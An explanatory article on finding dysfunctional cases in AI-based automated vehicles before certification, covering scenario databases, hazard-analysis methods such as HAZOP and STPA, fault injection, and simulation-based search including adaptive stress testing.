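# Finding the situations in which AI systems fail, and using scenario databases to test them before certification

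## What is a dysfunctional case, and where does testing for it fit in certification?

In pre-certification testing, an AI system's makers and outside testers search for situations in which it fails before an authority approves it for use. For an automated vehicle, engineers look for component failures, traffic conditions and weather in which the vehicle does not behave as its designers intended. They store each situation as a scenario in a database and run the vehicle through the scenarios in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. An authority then decides, partly on those results, whether the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. Scenario databases and approval rules are more developed in automated driving than in other fields, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

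A dysfunctional case is a situation in which a system does not do what it is meant to do, whether or not any part of it has broken. The term follows French safety engineering, where engineers first write a functional analysis, which sets out what each part of a system should do, and then an *analyse dysfonctionnelle*, which sets out how each part can fail to do it. In *Fiabilisation d’un système mécatronique dès la phase de conception*, Demri, Charki and colleagues (2007) did this for a small system in which a computer, two sensors and three valves keep the water in two tanks between limits. They listed the ways each valve can fail, with the causes and effects. They found that a failed sensor or computer strongly affects whether a tank overflows, while an inlet valve stuck open floods its tank only if the drain valve fails too.

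Nearly every entry in that table begins with a defective part, and "dysfunctional" is still sometimes used in that narrow sense. PRISSMA's *Work Packages*, the plan of a French project on approving AI-based vehicles that ran from 2021 to 2024, uses the word for what testers provoke by injecting faults. Other French usage is broader. Quebec's language office, in OQLF's *dysfonctionnement informatique*, defines a computer dysfunction as poor, irregular or abnormal functioning, without specifying a cause. *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), the white paper that closed the PRISSMA project, allows for three causes when a vehicle behaves unacceptably: a failed component, an ordinary software error, or an error in AI-based software. The broad sense is necessary for AI because a neural network can misread a street while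 every component passes its diagnostics.

### Faults, insufficiencies and triggering conditions

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when a component or system stops behaving as intended because of a fault. For example, a corroded connector in a radar is a fault, and the radar fails if the corrosion stops it from reporting the car ahead. Engineers call protection against hazards caused by such failures functional safety, and the car industry's standard for it is ISO 26262.

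A camera in perfect working order can still miss a pedestrian because the sun is low behind them. A new camera of the same model would miss the pedestrian too, because the problem is in the design. A design limit that can cause harm even when every part works is called a functional insufficiency. The European Commission classes functional insufficiencies under "operational safety", along with foreseeable misuse and disturbances such as fog and shadows. The corresponding standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

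Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe two forms of insufficiency in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, PRISSMA's report on testing and auditing these vehicles. One is a performance limitation, such as a sensor's range or contrast, and the other is an insufficient specification. Their example of the second is the word "pedestrian", which may or may not include a person in a wheelchair. If nobody settled that when collecting the training images, the detector may ignore wheelchair users and still meet its written requirements.

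An insufficiency does harm only when something in the scene, called the triggering condition, brings it out. A condition is a trigger if the scenario fails with it but ends acceptably once it is removed. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian at noon but not at sunset, on the same approach and at the same speed. The insufficiency is the camera's poor contrast against glare, and the trigger is the low sun. Régnier and colleagues describe a search in which analysts work from known triggers to further insufficiencies (glare may also impair the reading of traffic lights) and from known insufficiencies to further triggers, such as a tunnel exit or headlights on a wet road.

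It is much harder to distinguish a fault from an insufficiency in a neural network than in a sensor. The SOTIF process assumes that the maker has already demonstrated the system's functional safety. Régnier and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Developers cannot fully specify what the model should recognise, and at the time of the project they could hardly ever isolate a defect inside a network. Without isolating the defect, they probably cannot tell whether a missed pedestrian results from a mistake in building the network or from a limit of its design. Testers can therefore examine only the network's behaviour and the situations that produce it.

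### From a sentence to a test

Whether a failure counts against a system depends first on where its designers meant it to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions they designed it for, including weather, places, times of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. For a trial in Paris, the PRISSMA partners put car following, obstacle avoidance and pedestrian crossings inside the ODD, and roundabouts, U-turns and motorway ramps outside it. The partners left out roundabouts because the test track had none, according to Régnier and colleagues. An ODD can therefore reflect what the testers could test as much as what the vehicle can do.

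Testers describe situations inside the ODD as scenarios, at three levels of detail. The UN's vehicle-regulation working group and the French transport ministry both use these levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario gives each element a range of values or a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each element, so that another laboratory can repeat it.

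A car cutting in ahead shows the difference. In the functional scenario, a vehicle from the adjacent lane moves into the automated car's lane and becomes the nearest vehicle in front of it. *Glossaire Safety & Validation* (Brini and Arnoux, 2021), a French industry glossary, gives a similar definition that also covers a vehicle moving in behind. The figures for the other two levels are invented for illustration.

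| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 40 to 130 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Gap when it enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 10 m |
| Duration of its lane change | 2 to 6 s | 3 s |

In the concrete scenario, the automated car closes on the other at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. Dividing the gap by that speed gives a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. A gap of 60 metres would give 7.2 seconds, which few people would call dangerous, but both cases belong to the same logical scenario. In steps of 10 km/h, 5 metres and 1 second, these four ranges yield 8 × 10 × 12 × 5 = 4,800 concrete scenarios, and adding rain, darkness or a motorcycle would increase that number. Many of these scenarios are harmless because the other car is pulling away. Choosing which to run is a matter of coverage,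 the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests include.

Brini and Arnoux use "test case" only for a concrete scenario together with a requirement and a criterion for passing it. Here the requirement might be that the automated car avoids a collision, and the criterion might be that the gap never falls below one metre.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The European Commission also sorts scenarios by what they demand of the driving system. In the wording of 2022 (the current consolidated version dates from March 2026) there are three classes:

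- Nominal traffic scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations inside the ODD, with no critical interaction with other traffic, in which the system operates normally.
- Critical scenarios involve edge cases, meaning unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability, or operational insufficiencies. They lead to emergency operation, in which the system must act promptly to limit harm. Heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras are among the examples, as are human factors and miscommunication.
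- Failure scenarios involve the failure of a component of the driving system or the vehicle. Operation may stay normal or become an emergency, depending on whether a minimum level of safety remains.

Régnier and colleagues object that the line between nominal and critical is blurred. A scenario that begins as nominal can turn critical under certain conditions. A near miss is not nominal, but it is not necessarily critical either. Some manufacturers now use an intermediate class, "nominal on degraded conditions", and design a separate, more cautious driving mode for it. People who label training and test data also disagree about mild cases. Above all, how critical a scenario is depends on the function under test.

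The cut-in illustrates this last point. If the other car holds its speed, the automated car must brake at a rate of at least v² / (2(d − vt)) to avoid contact, where v is the closing speed, d the gap and t the delay before braking starts. With the values above, a system that reacts within 0.1 seconds needs 3.8 m/s², which is firm braking. One that takes 0.5 seconds needs 6 m/s², an emergency stop, and one that takes a full second needs more than 20 m/s², which no ordinary tyre can deliver. The same 10-metre cut-in is unpleasant for one vehicle and certain to end in a crash for another, so no label assigned to the scenario in advance can be right for both.

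Read literally, the EU definition also leaves out the worst outcome, because it covers only systems that notice the danger. In its own example, a system that fails to detect a pedestrian because of low sun would keep driving instead of going into emergency operation. The sources also classify rain differently. The European Commission gives it as an example of a critical condition, while Régnier and colleagues would count a shuttle caught in rain that is outside its ODD as a failure scenario, although no component has failed.

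Their remedy is to let the manufacturer set the boundaries between classes for its own system, document them and submit them to audit. The class then determines how much testing a scenario gets. Nominal scenarios get an audit and a light sample of tests. Degraded conditions get a denser sample, to check that the vehicle changes mode when it should. Where the system ought to avoid an accident but its behaviour is uncertain, testers sample systematically, and where it can only make the crash less severe, experts choose the tests. Régnier and colleagues see no use in testing accidents that no action could avoid, though someone first has to establish that the accident is unavoidable for that vehicle. The objection is sound and so, mostly, is the remedy, but if two manufacturers may label the same cut-in differently, the number of critical scenarios each has passed can no longer be used to compare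 their vehicles.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 divides scenarios differently, into four groups, according to whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The low sun can pass through three of these groups. It is an unknown hazardous scenario until an analyst or a test driver identifies it, and then it is known and hazardous. If engineers then add a sensor that glare does not affect, and tests confirm the improvement, it becomes known and safe. The fourth group, unknown and safe, contains scenarios that the vehicle would handle well but that nobody has identified.

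The purpose of testing differs by group. For known hazardous scenarios, testers measure how the system responds and compare the remaining risk with a criterion fixed in advance. In the process Régnier and colleagues describe, if the risk is too high, the design team changes the system and takes it through the whole SOTIF process again. Testers use known safe scenarios to check that a change has not broken what used to work. This check matters more with machine learning, because retraining a network to fix one case can worsen its performance on others. Arbaretier and colleagues report that the state of the art did not yet offer a full solution to this problem. Unknown safe scenarios need no dedicated effort, though a broad search will find many of them.

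Unknown hazardous scenarios are difficult to handle because nobody can list them. Testers look for them by varying parameters in simulation, driving in real traffic, and continuing to collect data after approval. Each scenario they discover moves into the known group, where engineers can deal with it. Testers can only estimate what remains undiscovered, and doing so by driving alone takes a very large number of miles. Arbaretier and colleagues regard the set of possible situations as infinite and consider an exact proof of safety illusory. The approval process therefore does not rest on test results alone.

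### From analysis to approval

Certification starts with the manufacturer, which declares the ODD, describes the system and analyses its hazards. Practice differs on who then chooses the scenarios. In PRISSMA's method, as Arbaretier and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer supplies the ODD, the architecture and the sensor layout, while a separate evaluation team supplies the scenarios, the measures and the pass thresholds. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer selects nominal, critical and failure scenarios and reports them to the authority. The authority audits the file and sets its own test programme, which it or its technical service (the test body it designates) runs or witnesses. Simulation may supply only part of this evidence.

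The authority tests only a sample of scenarios. Régnier and colleagues assume that by this stage the supplier has repeated its own tests so often that the chance of seeing dangerous behaviour is almost nil. The authority's tests are meant to show that the real vehicle matches the audited documents, and to probe scenarios that experts think the supplier covered too thinly. Finding dysfunctional cases is therefore mainly the supplier's job, and a case that first appears in the authority's tests suggests that the supplier's search was poor.

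The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Type approval, by contrast, is an authority's certificate that a type of vehicle meets the rules. A French operator that wants to run driverless shuttles needs both, because French law treats the route, the remote supervision and the maintenance as parts of one transport system. Régnier and colleagues describe four stages:

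| Stage | Who prepares it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval of the vehicle | Manufacturer | Technical service and type-approval authority |
| Design case for the technical system, for a type of route | System designer | Accredited independent bodies |
| Preliminary safety case for the actual route, with the test programme | Transport service organiser | Accredited independent bodies |
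| Safety case, with all tests and results | Transport service organiser | Accredited independent bodies |

A state technical service accredits the independent bodies in seven fields, from embedded systems to cybersecurity. The organiser makes the final decision to open the service, but needs positive reviews of all three cases.

The PRISSMA partners considered three standards for how strong the argument must be: formal proof, objective evidence that the risk stays below a set level with a stated confidence, and assurance that the developer worked carefully. They chose the second. However, Arbaretier and colleagues, who call exact proof illusory, also recommend auditing the quality of the engineering process, which brings back part of the third and weakest standard. Their recommendation seems reasonable given what tests could deliver in 2024. In the project's road trial, on a 2.5-kilometre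 route between three Paris railway stations, the team still had to pick the relevant scenarios out of the video by hand, and the trial only partly reached its dry-run phase.

The search for failures continues after approval. An independent body audits the French operator's safety management every year, and each dysfunction in service requires a diagnosis. The operator can replace a failed part, but an error in a learned model requires more testing and a new approval, which Arbaretier and colleagues estimate can take up to six months to a year for each level of update.

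## How are such cases worked out from hazard analysis?

Engineers can work out many dysfunctional cases before any test by describing the system, asking in a fixed order how each part could go wrong, and tracing what would follow on the road. But Gava, in *Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices*, a PRISSMA study, argues that analysts can identify triggering conditions only once the designers have specified the sensor and AI technologies. Low sun, for example, strongly affects a camera but has very little effect on a radar.

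### Guide words

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to analyse flows through pipework. Analysts pair a parameter, such as pressure, with each of a few guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less". For each pair they ask what it would mean, what could cause it and what harm could follow. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts the method to learned perception by applying the guide words to the vehicle's "world model", its internal picture of its surroundings. The decision software has nothing else to check that picture against, so if the picture is wrong, a correct decision rule can still produce a dangerous manoeuvre.

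The analysis covers one scenario at a time. The analysts write down the type of road, the vehicle's goal, any limits on weather, the other actors, and what counts as success or failure. They then take each piece of information the function needs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, through ten guide words. Seven of them show the range:

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Real example |
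|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | A pedestrian partly hidden behind another at a crossing |
| More | Reports more elements than are relevant | Joins in concrete taken for painted taxiway lines |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | A cloud taken for a crossing truck |
| Other than | Assigns the wrong class | The moon taken for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Flips the sign of a value | None given |
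| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | Uber test vehicle, Tempe, Arizona |
| Intermittent | Loses and regains an object, or keeps changing its class | The same crash |

In Tempe, the Uber software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the vehicle struck and killed her, but did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. US accident investigators found that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It reclassified her repeatedly, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted she would travel along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road.

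Not every deviation is dangerous, so the analysts have to judge each one in context. The phantom truck disappears as the car drives on, but a phantom amber light may make the car slow down when the driver behind does not expect it. For each dangerous deviation, the analysts write a safety requirement. For example, applying "reverse" to the distance ahead gives a negative distance, which the software is required to reject. Even requirements that seem obvious are worth writing down. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

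### A checklist for computer vision

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guide words to computer vision as a whole. They modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects, enters a camera and becomes data for an algorithm. They counted anything that loses information on the way as a hazard. They divided the flow into seven locations, described them with 52 parameters, and examined every parameter with 17 guide words, giving 884 combinations.

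For each combination, several experts independently wrote down what it could mean, what consequences it would have and what hazard would result. "No" applied to an object's texture means a uniform surface, on which an algorithm finds no reliable points to match. "Close" applied to reflectance means a reflecting object is nearer than expected, and the algorithm may mistake the reflected scene for a real one. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, and the list had 947 entries.

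The team then applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 entries relevant, rejected 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant hazards and found 34 in Middlebury 2006, 57 in Middlebury 2014, and 76 (26%) in KITTI, a collection of road scenes.

They also outlined the hazards in the images and ran six algorithms. Error rates inside the outlines were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random positions gave about the same error as the whole image, so the small size of the areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI figures are weak evidence because fewer than half the pixels have a reference distance. A more serious limitation is that the experts chose the areas by eye, so the experiment shows only that people with the checklist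 can point to difficult parts of an image, not that the checklist is complete. Zendel (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, used an improved checklist and nine algorithms and again found that frames with hazards tended to be more difficult.

### Fault trees

Guide words lead the analyst from a deviation towards the harm, whereas a fault tree is built backwards from the harm. The analyst writes down an unwanted event and lists its possible causes, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. The analyst then does the same for each cause until only elementary events remain. In Zendel and colleagues' example, a car hits the one in front if its speed is too high AND its braking is insufficient.

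A fault tree for learned perception must include causes other than broken parts. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes a chain of causes that fits this form well. Glare and a weakness in the detector together make the camera miss the vehicle ahead. The miss matters only if later stages, such as object tracking, fail to compensate for it, and it causes harm only in a dangerous situation, such as close following on a motorway. The collision therefore requires glare AND a weak detector AND a tracking failure AND a short following distance. A tester can use the tree to specify a scenario where the car closely follows another vehicle and glare from low sun lasts longer than the tracker can compensate for.

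Fault trees also make it easy to multiply probabilities as if failures were independent, which is risky here. Suppose a detector misses one frame in a hundred. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. But the sun stays low for the whole approach, so if it caused the first miss, it will probably cause the tenth as well.

### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem and covers accidents in which every component worked. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) sets out the steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the structure of controllers, commands and feedback, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

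*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the braking command of a learned planner, they give these cases:

- The planner does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- It brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes too late to stop in time.
- It releases the brake before the pedestrian has left the lane.

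The last step is to look for causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separates cases in which the controller issues an unsafe command from those in which the vehicle does not carry out a safe one. Many unsafe commands come from a flawed process model, which is the controller's own picture of what it controls. For example, a planner may release the brake because its model no longer contains the pedestrian. This is the same failure as the "no" entry in the guide-word table, but traced back from the unsafe command. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer HAZOP for the sensing, because information flows there but nothing issues commands.

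STPA takes a lot of expert labour and is poorly suited to neural networks. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that most existing studies covered only operation after deployment, and that none analysed anything smaller than a whole component. Such an analysis treats a network as a single box and can easily miss a mistake in its training data. The paper proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning, among other cases.

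### From hazards to scenarios: a shuttle in the rain

These methods produce hazards, while a tester needs scenarios. An annex to the PRISSMA testing report by Régnier and colleagues builds scenarios by crossing the ODD with the objects and events that the vehicle must detect and respond to. It adds complexity in three stages:

1. Analysts list every piece of infrastructure in the ODD and pair it with the manoeuvres it allows and the responses they expect. They leave out traffic and weather.
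2. They add reasonably likely actions by other road users, which may require new manoeuvres and responses.
3. They go back over all these scenarios and add weather and "masks", which hide things from the sensors. A mask can be a wall, scaffolding, a parked van, a moving lorry or fog, and worn road markings count as well.

A hypothetical shuttle runs at 20 km/h on a fixed urban route, and its ODD allows light rain but not heavy showers. Stage one is a straight street with a pedestrian crossing, where the shuttle should drive on if the crossing is clear. In stage two, a pedestrian steps out, and in stage three, it rains.

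The shuttle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one, so it needs 5.9 metres to stop in the dry and 7.9 metres in the wet. It normally detects pedestrians at 25 metres, but the shower cuts this to 7 metres. A detection range of 25 metres is ample on a wet road, and 7 metres is just enough on a dry one, but when the road is wet and the range is 7 metres, the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 8 km/h. A tester who varied one condition at a time would miss this case. At 15 km/h the shuttle would need only 5 metres to stop on the wet road.

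But this shower lies outside the ODD. Under UN requirements reprinted by the French transport ministry, the system must also recognise the limits of its ODD, anticipate foreseeable exits from it and fall back when a condition no longer holds. The shuttle may therefore also fail by not noticing that the rain has passed the limit, noticing too late, or stopping somewhere dangerous, such as on a tram track. Combining these failures with the infrastructure from stage one gives a separate scenario for each place where the shower could begin.

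The annex covers this only in part. It requires parameter ranges that include the boundaries of the ODD, so it covers a shower right at the limit. But it leaves out failure scenarios, the category in which Régnier and colleagues themselves place a shuttle caught in rain outside its ODD. Anyone who follows the annex to the letter would have to add a shower beyond the limit separately.

### The French and Japanese schemes

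The annex takes its masks and much of its structure from the transport ministry's infrastructure and transport directorate, the DGITM. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) draws scenarios from four sources: the design process, accidents, risk analysis and driving. The design process supplies the ordinary situations the vehicle must handle. Driving, physical or simulated, is meant to reveal rare dangers that the other three sources have missed.

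DGITM describes each scenario in five layers: the fixed surroundings, the vehicle's own manoeuvre, the hazard, the response, and whatever impairs that response. Suppose a lorry ahead changes lane and reveals a cyclist. The cyclist is the hazard, and the lorry belongs to the fifth layer because it delayed detection. If the lorry also blocks the lane, it is also a hazard, which gives the analysts another scenario with the same objects.

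The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association instead sorts disturbances by the part of the driving task they affect: perception, traffic or vehicle control. Rain on a lidar is a perception disturbance, a car cutting in is a traffic disturbance, and a slippery road is a vehicle-control disturbance. The French fifth layer groups poor visibility with poor grip, whereas the Japanese division makes it clearer which subsystem has to handle each disturbance. However, the shuttle's collision involves two of the Japanese classes at once, so testers have to combine them. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) considers the two approaches comparable, since both generate a broad range of scenarios before selecting any. It adds that the Japanese approach needs a reference for human behaviour to determine what is "reasonably foreseeable".

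The same document contains a list of functional scenarios, which officials and technical experts drew up at a seminar in September 2024. They worked through seven overlapping families:

| Family | Example from the list |
|---|---|
| Driving-test manoeuvres | Joining a main road with reduced visibility |
| Frequent accident types | A parked driver opens a door into the road |
| Conflicts at intersections | A parked vehicle hides a pedestrian |
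| Vulnerable users elsewhere | A child runs after a ball |
| Secondary accidents | Braking for an object that other drivers cannot see |
| Extra caution | A crowd on the pavement near a school |
| Courtesy | Slowing down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians |

The scenario list is meant to expose omissions. If the ODD covers a listed scenario that the manufacturer never considered, the authority has grounds to suspect that the manufacturer missed other foreseeable situations too. Passing every scenario on the list would not prove a vehicle safe, and DGITM does not want it read as proof.

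The manufacturer must also find the most severe version of each scenario, assuming that a system that can handle it can handle any milder version. That assumption is reasonable for braking distance but doubtful for a learned detector, because AI can be highly non-linear, as Gava notes. Such a detector might recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain but miss the same person in drizzle.

### Injecting faults

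Neither the PRISSMA annex nor DGITM's method generates component failures. Testers cover these by fault injection, which means running a scenario, deliberately introducing a fault, and observing what the vehicle does. They take the fault from a table of failure modes, like the one Demri and colleagues drew up for their valves, or from the end of a branch in a fault tree. They choose when the fault starts and how long it lasts, and run the same scenario without it for comparison. Testers can base the pass criteria on the UN requirements: the system should detect the fault, adapt its driving to the severity, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop if it can no longer drive properly.

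Some camera faults test a system harder than others. Molloy and McDermid report that total camera failure is now rather rare, while manufacturers control intermittent failures and processing errors less well. Unplugging a camera is an easy test because the software can readily detect that the images have stopped, but a frozen image is harder to detect because it still looks like a street. If the image freezes for half a second, a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 2.8 metres on old information.

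Fault injection is less useful inside a neural network, where engineers can rarely isolate a defect. Testers can corrupt the network's inputs or outputs. But if the network fails to detect wheelchair users because of its training data, testers have no fault to inject, since the defect is already present in every run.

### What analysts fail to imagine

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts list only the hazards they can imagine. A direct test would compare a hazard list written before launch with the failures that later occurred in service. The evidence here is less direct, but it mostly supports the objection.

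DGITM published its first list of descriptors, the building blocks of its scenarios, in February 2022. By June it had compared the list with a scenario database, national accident records and other lists of hazards, and had found gaps. It added what lies beside the lane, the road surface, potholes, and motorised scooters on the pavement, all of them ordinary. When a method builds scenarios by combining descriptors, one missing descriptor rules out every test that needs it. DGITM had always meant to extend the list, but the seminar in 2024 again produced scenarios that earlier lists lacked.

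CV-HAZOP also grew, from 947 entries to the roughly 1,500 that Murschitz reported three years later in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (2018). Some new entries may only split older ones, so the growth does not measure how many serious hazards the experts had missed. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the guide words because of malfunctions that had already happened, although they concede that "no" could have covered it.

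Recorded data also has gaps, and the analysts identified many hazards that it lacked. Of the 289 hazards that the CV-HAZOP experts considered relevant to stereo vision, 213 did not appear in KITTI. Many of the effects missing from all three datasets involve several light sources, the medium that light passes through, or the sensor itself.

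## How are they found by searching in simulation?

Analysts can list every factor in a dangerous situation and still miss the combination that causes a crash. In a simulator, testers can try thousands of combinations, and a search algorithm can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. But the algorithm varies only the parameters that the analysts gave it, so it cannot find failures that occur only when some other parameter changes.

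### The search problem

A search starts from a logical scenario whose parameters form a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For the car cutting in, x contains two speeds, a gap and the duration of the lane change. It can also contain triggering conditions such as glare. The methods that Zhang and colleagues reviewed look for dangerous traffic situations, triggering conditions, or combinations of the two.

The simulator runs the system under test with one set of values for x and records what happens. The testers reduce the recording to a single number, the criticality measure, such as the shortest time to collision during the run. The algorithm then searches the allowed ranges of x for values that push this number past a threshold or cause a crash. If the shortest time to collision falls from 5 seconds to 3, the last change to x made the situation more dangerous. Recording only "crash" or "no crash" would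 give the algorithm no direction until the first crash.

The time to collision used earlier, T = d / v for a gap d and a closing speed v, assumes that both vehicles hold their speed. Régnier and colleagues give a version for vehicles that accelerate or brake, in which T is the smallest positive solution of

d − vT − ½aT² = 0

where a is the rate at which the closing speed grows. They list several related measures. The table applies them to the earlier cut-in at 100 and 70 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, for a car that can brake at up to 8 m/s².

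| Measure | Meaning | Value for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-vehicle time | Gap divided by the automated car's own speed | 0.4 s |
| Time to collision | Gap divided by closing speed | 1.2 s |
| Time to collision if the other car brakes at 3 m/s² | Solution of the equation above | 1.0 s |
| Time to brake | Time left before the car must start braking | 0.7 s |
| Required deceleration | v² / 2d, with no delay | 3.5 m/s² |

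The choice of measure affects what the search can find. Two cars travelling one metre apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, so a search guided by that measure alone would rate them as perfectly safe. Inter-vehicle time would show the danger. The simple formula for time to collision also covers only vehicles in the same lane. For crossing traffic, Régnier and colleagues describe a worst-case version that draws a circle around everywhere each road user could have reached, expands the circles over time, and records when they first touch.

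### Why random sampling wastes most of its runs

The grid of 4,800 cut-ins gives a rough idea of how many runs are wasted, assuming that the other car holds its speed and the automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². In 2,160 runs, the other car is at least as fast, so the gap never closes. Only 490 runs end in a crash, and 295 of those crashes would happen even if the automated car braked instantly. In the other 195, about 4% of all runs, a faster reaction would have avoided the crash.

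Real traffic produces far fewer crashes, because drivers rarely cut in so violently. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) simulated a two-lane highway on which the other vehicles behaved as recorded drivers do. In about 234 million tests of 400 metres each, the crash rate was 1.58 per ten million tests, which works out to about 37 crashes in 94 million kilometres.

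### Evolutionary and surrogate-model search

Evolutionary search improves a population of scenarios over many rounds. For the cut-in, it could work like this:

1. Draw 50 cut-ins at random and run them.
2. Rank them by shortest time to collision and discard the safer half.
3. Make new cut-ins from the survivors, for example by taking the speeds from one and the gap from another, and change a few values slightly.
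4. Run the new cut-ins and repeat from step 2.

The search algorithm needs only the score of each simulated run, so it works on driving software that the testers cannot inspect. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, mention an earlier evolutionary search for obstacle layouts that found failures manual and random tests often missed. They object that such methods rely on random mutations and need a lot of configuration.

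If each run takes minutes, testers can train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the criticality of scenarios they have not yet run. The algorithm simulates only the scenarios whose predicted criticality is highest or most uncertain, then retrains the surrogate on the results. This works well where criticality changes smoothly, but less well for a learned detector, because results at nearby parameter values may be a poor guide to the result in between.

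Both kinds of search tend towards extremes. If the only aim is a short time to collision, the cut-in search will end with the automated car at 130 km/h, the other at 40 km/h and a gap of 5 metres. Avoiding that crash would require braking at more than 60 m/s², so testers learn nothing about the car from it. They can reject any scenario whose required deceleration exceeds what tyres can deliver. The population also tends to fill with near-copies of the first bad case, which testers can counter by scoring failures higher if they differ greatly from those already found.

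Other failures are trivial because they occur outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) let a learning agent control the simulated conditions. It learned to create dense fog, which disabled the vehicle's perception and stopped it mid-drive. If dense fog lies outside the ODD, the run shows only how the vehicle behaves when it leaves the ODD. That is worth testing once, but a search that keeps returning to the fog will find no other failures, so testers normally restrict the simulated conditions to the ODD.

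### Adaptive stress testing

Another way to discourage far-fetched failures is to search for the most likely one. This is the aim of adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat as a game against the system under test. At each time step t, the algorithm chooses a disturbance uₜ, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sidestep. A probability model gives p(uₜ | sₜ), the likelihood of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. The algorithm looks for the sequence with the highest product

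p(u₀ | s₀) × p(u₁ | s₁) × …

among all sequences that end in a failure.

The algorithm learns by reinforcement, trying sequences and adjusting to the reward. The reward for each ordinary step is log p(uₜ | sₜ), which becomes more negative as the disturbance becomes less likely. A run that ends in failure gets a fixed bonus, while any other run gets a penalty proportional to its miss distance, which is how far it was from a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure scores highest among the failures. For example, a pedestrian's single lunge with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, while five hesitant steps, each with a probability of one in ten, score −11.5 in total. If both lead to a collision, the hesitation scores higher.

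In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) apply this search to a pedestrian crossing. The car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 m/s, and the algorithm controls both the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors. They point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. But they acknowledge that the search can get stuck on a locally best answer. If it does, the bound does not hold. Even a correct bound applies only to individual sequences, and thousands of slightly less likely ones could add up to a larger risk.

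The best-documented use is in aviation. Lee and colleagues helped validate ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

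The agency supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. The algorithm therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of disturbances directly, and it could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It arranged the seed sequences in a tree and extended the branches that had scored well, adding a bonus to the scores of branches it had rarely tried.

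The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, it found none. They had chosen starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, so the 18% is not an accident rate. The search may also have missed failures, so finding none in an encounter doesn't prove that ACAS X would always handle it.

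Some of the failures were more useful to find than others. In one group, three aircraft exchanged contradictory coordination messages and all received the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. In other cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the advice sent one back towards the other.

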